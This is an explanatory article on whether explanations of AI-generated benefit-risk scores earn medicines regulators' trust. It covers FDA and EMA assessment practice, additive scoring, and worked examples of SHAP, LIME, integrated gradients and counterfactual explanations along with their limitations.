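# Explaining AI benefit-risk scores to medicines regulators: do explanations earn trust?

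## What a benefit-risk score is and what trusting one means

A benefit-risk score is a number that combines a medicine's favourable and unfavourable effects, weighting each effect by how much it matters. It comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that are good and bad in different ways. Sponsors, the companies that develop medicines, can use such a score to compare a new drug with a placebo, a rival drug or another dose of the same drug. Vendors now offer to do part or all of this work with machine learning or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The score has to persuade assessors, the regulator's staff who evaluate the evidence on a medicine, whom the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls reviewers.

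When a model produces the score, an assessor usually can't tell from the number how the model reached it, so developers attach an explanation. The explanation might give the assessor a good reason to trust the score, or it might only make the assessor more willing to accept it. To tell which, we need to know how regulators currently judge benefits and risks, which they mostly do without a score.

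### How regulators weigh a medicine today

US law allows the FDA to approve a new drug only if it is safe and effective for the use its label describes. Every drug can do harm, so "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA's guidance for sponsors, describes the Benefit-Risk Framework, the grid FDA reviewers use to make that judgement. Its four rows are analysis of the condition, current treatment options, benefit, and risk and risk management. Each row has one column for the evidence and its uncertainties and another for the reviewer's conclusions and reasons. Reviewers fill in the grid in prose, then write an overall conclusion, also in prose, that brings the rows together.

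The top two rows can decide the outcome even though they don't describe the drug itself. A risk of liver injury that would be tolerable in a drug for an untreatable cancer could rule out a preventive medicine for healthy people, and the FDA tells sponsors to expect less tolerance of serious risk where safer treatments exist.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has two lead assessors write up their views independently and then merge them into one position for its committee. Their report includes an effects table, which lists the effects that drive the decision, favourable ones first. For each effect, the table gives a short description, the result in each treatment group, the strength of the evidence with its uncertainties, and references. The EMA's template for assessors (2025) requires fewer than ten effects, and ideally fewer than seven.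 Kouroumalis of the EMA said the table was meant to improve consistency, transparency and communication. The agency had first run a pilot, described in its *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014), which it intended to cover at least ten products.

The template includes an example for illustration, an unnamed drug for a liver disease at two doses. Three of its rows, simplified, look like this:

| Effect | 40 µg/kg a day | 120 µg/kg a day | Placebo | Main uncertainty |
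|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in bile acids in the blood | 10 of 23 | 4 of 19 | 0 of 20 | Clinical relevance unclear |
| Relief of itching | 17 of 23 | 9 of 19 | 4 of 20 | None listed |
| Diarrhoea | 9 of 23 | 4 of 19 | 1 of 20 | Safety during active disease unclear |

The lower dose did better than the higher one on both benefits but caused more diarrhoea. The table does not show whether the extra relief is worth the extra diarrhoea. Assessors address that in the passages that follow, where the EMA asks them to make "clinical value judgements" about the importance of each effect and then to state the balance of benefits and risks, quantifying the trade-offs "if possible".

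Domingues, Soárez and colleagues (2026) write in *Descriptive analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* that the FDA has kept to description, while the EMA has moved towards quantitative frameworks. The EMA's own documents only modestly support this contrast. A working group of the EMA's medicines committee recommended a "structured and mainly qualitative approach" when it proposed revising the report template. The agency later adopted PrOACT-URL, the eight-part decision framework from which the effects table comes, and described it as useful with or without a quantitative model. Both agencies allow a combined score, but neither requires one.

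### Why the decision stays in words

The FDA holds that benefit-risk assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". This is partly because some kinds of uncertainty are hard to put into a formula.

*A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment of oncology drug applications* (Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues, 2025) examines every uncertainty that assessors recorded in the benefit-risk sections of 64 public assessment reports on cancer drugs from 2011 to 2017. The team, several of whom work at the EMA, found 263 uncertainties, or about four per drug, and all of the drugs were approved. In 75% of cases there was too little information. In another 19% the information was unreliable, and in the rest it conflicted or its meaning for patients was unclear. About 65% of the uncertainties arose from the sponsor's choices in developing the drug,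 such as running no randomised trial.

A score can account for uncertainty that has a numerical range. If a trial estimates a response rate of between 35% and 50%, an analyst can run both ends of the range through the formula and report a range of scores. But missing data on older patients has no such range. In an example from Zafiropoulos and colleagues, incomplete data may mean a small trial in a very rare disease, for which a warning on the label might be enough, or a trial that stopped early after an unplanned look at the results, which might require a new study. Their scheme also doesn't measure how serious each uncertainty is, so their counts can't be turned into a penalty to subtract from a score. The study shows how much a single number would have to include or leave out, though it only classifies uncertainties and doesn't argue against scoring.

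The other obstacle is that weighing effects means deciding what matters, and to whom. The FDA describes a drug with modest benefits and unpredictable, irreversible harms. Some patients would gladly take it, but the agency may still refuse it because it judges for the whole population that would use the drug. More trial data would not settle that disagreement. *Clinical trial data and B/R assessment of medicines*, Hillege's slides for an EMA workshop, puts importance weights next to trial results, so a value judgement can be expressed as a number. The slides also quote the principle that a fair regulator owes the public the reasons behind its decisions, but a weight of 33% doesn't explain why an effect should count that much.

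Sponsors can submit extra analyses to the FDA, including ones that combine benefits and risks. The FDA expects to be able to review the method, data and assumptions in full, and says the results may inform its decision but don't determine it.

### The additive score

Sullivan, Zorenyi and colleagues (2023), in *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, describe how the drug company AstraZeneca sorts its assessments. Descriptive ones consist mainly of text. Semi-quantitative ones add effects tables or plots of the results. A fully quantitative assessment attaches a number to every key benefit and risk and arrives at a net figure, and for this the usual tool is multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores each option on several criteria, weights the criteria openly and adds up the result:

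*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the option's value on criterion *i*, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and *w*ᵢ is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1, so *S* also lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, an analyst compares a new drug with an existing one, the comparator, on efficacy, avoidance of serious harm and tolerability.

| Criterion | Weight | New drug: value | Weight × value | Comparator: value | Weight × value |
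|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding serious harm | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Tolerability | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| **Score** | | | **0.64** | | **0.60** |

The analyst uses a scale to convert trial results into values. Suppose the efficacy scale runs from a response in 20% of patients (value 0) to a response in 70% (value 1). A drug to which 60% respond then gets (60 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.80. The scale for serious harm might run from 10% of patients (value 0) down to none (value 1), so a drug that seriously harms 6% gets 0.40. A weight applies to the full range of its scale, so widening the range without adjusting the weight changes what the weight means.

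The new drug gains 0.15 on efficacy and loses 0.09 on serious harm and 0.02 on tolerability, so its total score is 0.04 higher than the comparator's. That difference has meaning only relative to the weights, and is not a probability or a share of patients. Moving 0.1 of the weight from efficacy to serious harm would put the comparator ahead.

In AstraZeneca's version of the sum, Sullivan and colleagues compare the total for benefits with the total for risks. In the example, that means scoring how much harm there is instead of how much the drug avoids. The new drug then scores 0.40 for benefit and 0.26 for risk, and the comparator 0.25 and 0.15, so the new drug's net score is still 0.04 higher. In either version, an analyst must not count the same event twice. In a trial meant to prevent strokes, a brain haemorrhage could appear both as a failure of efficacy and as a serious side effect, which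 would penalise the drug twice. Sullivan and colleagues know of no agreed best method for setting weights, and they accept that outsiders may prefer weights set by patient groups or independent experts to a sponsor's own.

### Where automation can enter

A model can take over any part of this calculation, and what an explanation needs to cover depends on which part it takes.

The most modest use of AI is extraction, in which a language model reads the trial reports and pulls out the figures. If the model in the example misread a serious harm rate of 6% as 3%, the new drug's score would rise from 0.64 to 0.73. But an assessor can catch the mistake by opening the trial report, so a reference to the right page is enough explanation. Regulators themselves use AI mostly for work of this kind. According to *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*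 (2026), the FDA has explored language models for document analysis, literature review and toxicity assessment. The agency also gives its staff a language model called Elsa, which helps with support tasks such as writing and summarising, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). The FDA has announced plans to extend its use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, to supporting reviews before approval. It is unclear how fast that will happen now that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have left.

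Estimation is harder to check because the model predicts an effect that no trial measured directly. It might predict long-term survival from a short-term change in tumour size, or the rate of a side effect in patients older than those in the trial. The sponsor's application doesn't contain the right answer, so an assessor has to judge the model's assumptions and track record.

A model can also set the weights, for example from surveys of patients or from past approvals. Weights learned from past approvals describe how regulators have behaved, so they will reproduce regulators' mistakes as well as their good judgments. If a regulator wanted to change its mind about some kind of harm, the score would still reflect its earlier decisions.

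In the most automated case, a model takes in the evidence and returns the whole score. If a large neural network returns 0.64, an assessor can't go through a list of weights and values to find one that looks wrong, as they could with an additive formula. Any explanation of the score has to come from another source.

Companies do offer products towards this far end, though the only descriptions of the two below come from their sellers. *The brave new world of predictive AI*, from the pharmaceutical services company Cencora, describes a "net benefit score" that combines the severity of the condition, the available therapies and the efficacy data with adverse events and plans for managing risk. The system is for companies preparing an application. It compares the planned application with past regulatory decisions, and Cencora suggests that it could help predict the chance of approval. Human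 experts check the output. The article gives no formula or error rate. Clément (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Regulators and Innovators with Real-Time Risk–Benefit Assessment*, argues for tools of the kind sold by ArcaScience, the company Clément founded. They would pool data from trials, patient registries and safety reports and simulate the trade-off between risk and benefit under different scenarios. Clément wants the tools' data, assumptions and performance to be open, so that regulators can trust the results. Neither the FDA nor the EMA decides by a score of this kind, and there is no sign that any other regulator does.

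### Three things that go by the name of trust

Clément hopes regulators will trust the outputs, but "trust" could mean several things, and a study that measures one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

The simplest definition of trust is a feeling that people report. A researcher shows assessors a score and asks them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agree with "I trust this system". These ratings are easy to collect, but they are compatible with almost any behaviour. An assessor can give the system a 6 and still redo the whole analysis by hand, or give it a 2 and accept the output to meet a deadline.

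Trust can also mean that the assessor accepts the output. This is closer to what matters because acceptance affects decisions, but it doesn't show whether the assessor was right to accept the output.

Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with how reliable the model is on the case at hand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model produces 100 scores, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. Two assessors each accept 80 of them. The first accepts 64 sound scores and 16 unsound ones, which is the average result of choosing 80 scores at random. The second accepts 76 sound scores and 4 unsound ones. Their acceptance rates are the same, and they might well report the same trust, but only the second assessor's trust follows the model's reliability. Accepting an unsound score is over-reliance, and rejecting a sound one is under-reliance. The first assessor made 16 errors of each kind, and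 the second made 4 of each. Experiments on human decisions can count both kinds.

An explanation that earns trust in this sense should therefore sometimes lower assessors' trust in a score. If it makes them more willing to accept every score, good or bad, it has only made them agree with the scores more often.

In the invented case, somebody knew which benefit-risk scores were sound, but nobody has that knowledge for a real medicine. Later experience may show that an estimate of harm was wrong, but it can't show that 0.3 was the wrong weight for serious harm. A model's scores can be compared with past regulatory decisions, but some of those decisions may have been bad. Trusting a score therefore means partly trusting its facts and partly agreeing with the values behind its weights, and an assessor can have good grounds for one without the other.

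### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. It can be either one without the other.

A model trained on past approvals might learn to give higher scores to applications from large companies because those tended to succeed. If it gives a large company's new drug 0.64 mainly because of the company's size, but the attached explanation cites strong efficacy data, the explanation is unfaithful, though any assessor would find it plausible. It does harm by hiding the fact that would have led the assessor to reject the score. A faithful explanation would have cited the company's size, and it would have been useful because the assessor would have seen that this was an absurd basis for the score.

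Faithfulness doesn't make a score correct, either. The table of weights and values above is a faithful account of how 0.64 came about, since the score is the sum it shows. It would be equally faithful if the analyst had miscopied the harm rate or chosen indefensible weights. A faithful account gives the assessor a chance to find such errors. Plausibility is useful too, because an explanation has to be understood to help, but an assessor can't infer that an explanation is true of the model from how sensible it sounds.

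### Three views of what should earn a regulator's trust

Some argue that a model's output should come with an explanation, because regulators have to give reasons for their decisions and an assessor can't answer for a number without knowing where it came from. Many of the available explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method generates them after the model has produced its output.

Others see explaining an opaque model's score afterwards as a poor substitute, and would avoid such models altogether. They prefer an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation from input to output, as with the additive score.

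A third camp bases trust on testing. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Regulators could likewise trust a model if tests show that it performs well in its context of use (its specific role and scope in answering a regulatory question).

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The first view is much less appealing if post-hoc explanations often misdescribe what the model computed, and less appealing still if people who see explanations accept more outputs without getting better at spotting the bad ones. The second view depends on whether a simple score can adequately represent the evidence, and the third on whether anyone can test a score that partly expresses a value judgement. In practice, it also matters what regulators' own staff have been willing to accept and what they have turned down.

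## How the explanation of a score is computed

For the additive score, subtracting the comparator's result from the new drug's on each criterion splits the new drug's lead into +0.15 for efficacy, −0.09 for serious harm and −0.02 for tolerability. This works because each criterion contributes to the score independently of the others.

Many post-hoc methods try to produce the same kind of account for a model with no table of weights to read. The result is a feature attribution, which gives each input (a "feature", in machine learning) a share of the credit or blame for one output. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, list SHAP and LIME among the widely used methods, and an EU draft on the manufacture of medicines names both. The methods all run the model on altered inputs and calculate each input's share from how the output changes, so the explanation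 depends heavily on which alterations the developer chose.

### Sharing out a joint effect

Suppose a sponsor replaces the formula with a model trained on past approvals, and the model has learned the same sum but also deducts 0.10 when the serious-harm value is below 0.5 and the tolerability value is below 0.65. The new drug's values are 0.40 and 0.60, so its score falls from 0.64 to 0.54. The comparator's score stays at 0.60 and is now the higher of the two.

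Subtraction no longer gives an answer, because only the two criteria together trigger the deduction. The usual way to divide the deduction between them is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, the company compares its profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, then takes a weighted average of the differences.

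In a scoring model, the inputs take the place of the employees. An input can't simply stay at home, since the model needs a number in every slot, so the comparator's value stands in for any input that is "absent". The formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*A*|! × (*n* − |*A*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*A* + *i*) − *f*(*A*) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution to input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs, which is three in the example. *A* is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |*A*| is the number of inputs in it. *f*(*A*) is the model's score when the inputs in *A* have the new drug's values and the rest have the comparator's. *f*(*A* + *i*) is the score when input *i* also has the new drug's value, so the second bracket is the change in the score when *i* joins the group. The sign Σ means that these changes are added up over every possible *A*.

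The first bracket is the weight on each change, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). The inputs can switch one at a time from the comparator's values to the new drug's, in any order, so three inputs have six possible orders. The weight is the share of those orders in which exactly the inputs in *A* switch before *i*.

To apply the formula, the developer needs the model's score for all eight mixtures of the two drugs:

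| Values taken from the new drug | Weighted sum | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the comparator) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Efficacy | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Serious harm | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Tolerability | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Efficacy, serious harm | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Efficacy, tolerability | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Serious harm, tolerability | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| All three (the new drug) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

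If tolerability switches before serious harm, the score falls by 0.02 (from 0.60 to 0.58, or from 0.75 to 0.73). If it switches after serious harm, it triggers the deduction and the score falls by 0.12. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the attribution to tolerability is the average, −0.07. The same calculation gives −0.14 for serious harm and +0.15 for efficacy. The three attributions add up to −0.06, which is the new drug's score of 0.54 minus the comparator's 0.60.

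SHAP divides the credit this way because, among methods that explain an output as a sum, only Shapley values meet three conditions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, sets them out. First, the attributions plus a base value must add up to the output. Second, an absent input must get an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's attribution must not fall.

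These are sensible conditions for dividing a total, but they don't guarantee that the shares correspond to anything inside the model. The example model makes a single deduction for a combination of two conditions, with no separate penalty of 0.05 for each. An assessor who saw only the three attributions would have nothing to indicate that this rule exists. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) offers a partial remedy, SHAP interaction values, which report the joint effects of pairs of inputs separately. In the example they would give −0.09 for serious harm, −0.02 for tolerability and −0.10 for the two together, which is much closer to what the model does. However, they make the explanation longer, since a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs, and an effect that needs three inputs at once is still spread over pairs and single inputs.

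### What an attribution does not predict

If patients tolerated the new drug as well as the comparator, its score would rise by 0.12, not the 0.07 an assessor might expect from the −0.07 attributed to tolerability. Raising the tolerability value from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 0.02 through the weight and removes the whole deduction of 0.10, which brings the score to 0.66. Matching the comparator on serious harm would add 0.19, though the attribution is −0.14. The attributions give the right answer only if both improve together, which would raise the score by 0.21, the sum of 0.14 and 0.07.

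This mismatch isn't limited to an invented model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the output and a base value, and when a model sums separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as a typical neural network, someone who sees only these attributions can't in general do better than guessing when predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

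The theorem covers the worst case over all the models a developer might have trained. For a purely linear model the attributions do support the inference, which is why it was correct for the additive score. But people also draw the inference for complex models. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who used Shapley values to study the entry criteria of clinical trials and took values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. The team recommends changing the input and running the model again instead. An assessor can find the score at a tolerability of 0.70 with one run.

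Even that run shows how the model behaves, not how the medicine does. Chen and colleagues point out that these calculations change the numbers entered into the model, not the things the numbers describe. A sponsor that wanted to improve tolerability might lower the dose, which would probably change efficacy and serious harm as well.

### The choice of baseline

So far the stand-in values have come from the comparator, but a developer could just as easily use another reference point, or baseline. Suppose the developer picks a typical older drug with values of 0.50 for efficacy, 0.70 for serious harm and 0.60 for tolerability. The model scores this drug at 0.58.

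| | Baseline: comparator | Baseline: typical older drug |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Efficacy | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Serious harm | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Tolerability | −0.07 | 0 |
| New drug's score | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The older drug and the new one have the same tolerability, so swapping one value for the other doesn't change the score, and tolerability gets an attribution of zero. Serious harm now accounts for the whole deduction. The score is the same, and each explanation is correct for its baseline. Raising tolerability to 0.70 would still add 0.12 to the score, even in the column where its attribution is zero. A sponsor that preferred not to discuss tolerability could choose the older drug as its baseline without making a false statement.

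Sometimes the baseline is arbitrary without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with sex as one of its inputs and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the developer codes men as 0, but −10 if the developer codes men as 1, even though the prediction is the same. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that the explanation can also change with how the data represent ordinary inputs such as age.

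*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. It traces the differences between them to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, what baseline to compare the case with, what path to follow between the two, which nearby cases to sample, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. Not every method involves all five. The paper proposes a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes attributions also reports the choices behind them. For a benefit-risk score, an assessor would need at least the baseline, printed beside the attributions.

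### How SHAP estimates Shapley values

SHAP usually uses many baselines, often the cases in the training data. If half the baselines were the comparator and half were the typical older drug, the attributions would be the averages of the two columns above: +0.15 for efficacy, −0.165 for serious harm and −0.035 for tolerability. They add up to −0.05, the difference between the average baseline score of 0.59 and the score of 0.54 being explained.

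Averaging makes the result less dependent on one odd choice, but the background data still determine what counts as normal. *VARSHAP* (2025) warns that when the replacement values come from the whole dataset, attributions may reflect average effects and mislead about subgroups, such as patients whom a factor affects differently from the general population. Attributions for a medicine that treats a rare childhood disease could mislead in the same way if most background cases were drugs for common adult conditions.

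The developer must also decide how to draw the replacement values. In what Chen and colleagues call the marginal approach, the software draws them from all the background cases, regardless of the remaining inputs. In the conditional approach, it draws them only from cases that fit those inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent of one another, and a drug's effects are rarely independent.

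Each approach has its own fault. The conditional approach can give credit to an input the model never uses. Suppose that large companies tend to submit stronger efficacy data, and that the model ignores company size. Knowing that a company is large makes strong efficacy more likely, which raises the expected score, so company size gets credit. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found this fault with a linear model of diabetes progression built on data from 442 patients. The model used three of its ten inputs, but the conditional approach also gave credit to the other seven.

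The marginal approach avoids that mistake but creates cases that could not exist. For example, it might combine the efficacy of a chemotherapy with the side effects of an eye drop. The model's score for that combination means little because the training data held nothing similar. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, use "interventional" for the marginal approach, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a procedure that follows the causal links between inputs. If a sponsor reports only "interventional SHAP values", the assessor cannot tell which calculation it ran.

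The other problem is the number of mixtures, which doubles with each extra input, so three inputs need 8 scores and 30 inputs need more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of mixtures and fits a weighted linear formula to the scores. Their weights make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit covers every mixture. With only a sample, the coefficients are estimates that may differ slightly between runs.

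In the running example, the fit can use all eight mixtures. The fitted formula starts at 0.60 and adds +0.15, −0.14 or −0.07 for each value taken from the new drug. It is exact for the comparator and the new drug, but because it is a sum, it is off by 0.05 for four of the six mixtures in between. For example, when only the serious-harm value comes from the new drug, the formula gives 0.46, but the model's score is 0.51.

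Exact values can be computed quickly for models built from decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no tests and are common for data in tables. Lundberg and colleagues developed an algorithm, TreeExplainer, that does this by using the structure of the trees. They estimated that a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease dataset, and more than three years to compute the interaction values. Even exact values still depend on the background data.

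### LIME's local fit

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, starts from a different idea. A complicated model may look simple if one stays close to a single case, in the way that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate variants of the case, run the model on each one, and give more weight to the variants closest to the original. They then fit a linear formula with only a few inputs, choosing its coefficients to make this sum as small as possible:

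Σ closeness(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]²

The sum runs over the variants *z*, where *f*(*z*) is the model's output and *g*(*z*) is the output of the simple formula. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. For a text, the variants are copies with some words deleted, and each coefficient corresponds to one word.

LIME has exposed models that rely on irrelevant information. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that for one message it had relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header and unrelated to either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Measuring accuracy on similar data would not have revealed the problem. LIME might also reveal that a model scored medicines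 by the size of the company, if company size was among the model's inputs.

The developer decides which variants count as close to the new drug, and in the running example this choice changes the coefficients. If the variants are so close that both conditions for the deduction always hold, every variant loses the same 0.10. The fit then returns the original weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which don't show the deduction. If tolerability instead varies evenly between 0.50 and 0.70, with serious harm still below 0.5 and all variants counting equally, the deduction no longer applies to some variants, and the coefficient for tolerability rises from 0.2 to about 0.76.

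Neither coefficient correctly predicts the effect of raising tolerability by 0.10, because a straight line can't follow a sudden step. The narrow fit implies a gain of 0.02 and the wide one a gain of about 0.08, but the true gain is 0.12. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist where the model bends sharply near the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing users the result. An assessor should want that figure, but a narrow neighbourhood can produce a perfect fit, as it does here, even when the score changes greatly just outside it.

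LIME coefficients and Shapley values also mean different things, even when they appear in similar bar charts. In this numerical version of LIME, a coefficient is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes, while a Shapley value is the amount that input contributes to the difference between the score and a baseline. For efficacy, the LIME coefficient is 0.5 and the Shapley value is +0.15, and both describe the same model correctly.

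### Integrated gradients for text

Some models a regulator might meet take text as input instead of a table. A language model given trial reports or patients' accounts of side effects has hundreds or thousands of words as input, too many for the full Shapley calculation. For neural networks, explanations based on gradients take less computation. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one input, or how much the output would change for a very small change in that input. Neural-network software computes gradients routinely because training depends on them.

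The gradient at the case itself can mislead. Suppose a network gives full marks for efficacy once 70% of patients respond. For a drug with a response rate of 80%, the slope is zero, because a slightly higher or lower rate would make no difference, even though efficacy has done a great deal for the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case:

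IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

Here *x* is the case and *b* is the baseline. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move from *b* to *x*. The integral is the average slope of the score for input *i* along the way, and multiplying it by the change in that input gives the attribution. In practice, the software averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the case and the baseline, as long as the score has no sudden jumps.

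The example model has a jump, which integrated gradients would miss. The model's slopes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 everywhere else on the line, so the method would return +0.15, −0.09 and −0.02, leaving out the deduction. These add up to +0.04, but the true difference is −0.06. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total, which would reveal the error here. Models made of decision trees change in jumps throughout, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that the method does not apply to them.

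Even where a model's output changes smoothly, integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole increase, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between the two points. The Shapley value credits each input with half, because neither could have raised the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

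The baseline problem also arises with text, because it isn't obvious how to represent a missing word to a model. Language models convert each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and Sundararajan and colleagues set all of these numbers to zero. Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) tried another solution in *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, a project at Sweden's medicines regulator, the Swedish Medical Products Agency. They explained four models that sort reports of side effects into serious and non-serious. This task is simpler than weighing benefits against risks, but a benefit-risk model might have to read the same kind of text.

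As the baseline for each report, the Swedish team used an equally long row of the placeholders that the models already used for hidden or unknown words. They reasoned that the blanks that pad out short texts would make a poor baseline, because the models had never been trained to pay attention to them. They also ran a related method, expected gradients, which compares each report with real texts, in this case all 2,997 reports in their development set. Because the models split words into pieces, the team summed the attributions for each word's pieces so that a person could read the result word by word.

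A list of highlighted words doesn't show how the model combined them. In "no serious harm", the meaning depends on "no" acting on the other two words, but an attribution gives each word its own number. Sundararajan and colleagues say they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. A language model can also write reasons for its score in full sentences. These look more like logic, but they are further output from the model, not the result of an attribution calculation.

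### Counterfactual explanations

An assessor can use a counterfactual explanation to see which input values led to the model's score and which other values would have produced a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that the loan would have been approved with an income of £45,000.

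A program finds the counterfactual by searching for a new set of inputs, *x*′, that makes this quantity small:

λ × [ *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ ]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *y*′ is the target score and *d* is the distance between the real inputs and the new ones. The program increases λ until the new score is close enough to *y*′. The search thus looks for the smallest change to the inputs that achieves this.

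In the running example, what would have brought the new drug up to at least the comparator's 0.60? Changing one input at a time gives three answers:

| Change | Size of change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerability from 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Serious harm from 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Efficacy from 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

All three counterfactuals are true. Tolerability has the smallest change in absolute terms, but which counterfactual is nearest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the input typically varies in the data. If tolerability typically varied by 0.02 between drugs and the other two inputs by 0.10, the distances would be 2.5 for tolerability, 1.0 for serious harm and 1.2 for efficacy, so a program that reported only the nearest counterfactual would report the one for serious harm. They therefore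 recommend showing several counterfactuals.

Unlike a loan applicant, who can try to earn more, a sponsor can't change its trial's results. But an assessor can use the counterfactual to see how close the score is to a sudden change. On the scale used earlier, a serious-harm value of 0.40 means that the drug seriously harmed 6% of patients, and 0.50 means 5%. If 200 patients took the drug, those values correspond to twelve patients and ten. A difference of two patients moves the score by 0.13 and reverses the ranking of the drugs, so the assessor would have good reason, not apparent from any of the attributions above, to check how the trial's doctors classified each of the twelve cases.

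The search can propose cases that make no sense. Wachter and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. Some of the first counterfactuals gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4. When the team allowed only 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race and none for a white student did, which exposed the model's bias.

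In any model, the score depends on the inputs that a counterfactual changes, but it may still depend on those left unchanged, because the search stops at the first change that is small enough. For example, the counterfactual for tolerability leaves serious harm unchanged, but the deduction it removes depends on both.

### From single cases to a global summary

Everything described so far explains one score for one medicine, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on a model at all would want to know how it behaves in general. Common practice is to compute SHAP values for many cases, drop the plus and minus signs, and average them for each input. This ranks the inputs by the average size of their contribution. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that this ranking omits the direction of each effect, its statistical uncertainty, and how faithful and stable the explanation is. In the running example, efficacy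 would appear as 0.15 and serious harm as 0.14, with nothing to show that they move the score in opposite directions.

Averages also hide rare effects, which is a serious flaw in drug safety. Suppose that signs of liver failure take 0.30 off the score of two drugs in every hundred and don't affect the others. The average attribution for these signs is 0.006, so they would rank below an input that moves every score by only 0.02. Lundberg and colleagues found this problem in a model of the risk of death, built on health data from 14,407 people. Some medical measurements had low average importance but large effects for a few individuals. They plotted one dot per person for each input, so that a few large effects are visible as a long tail.

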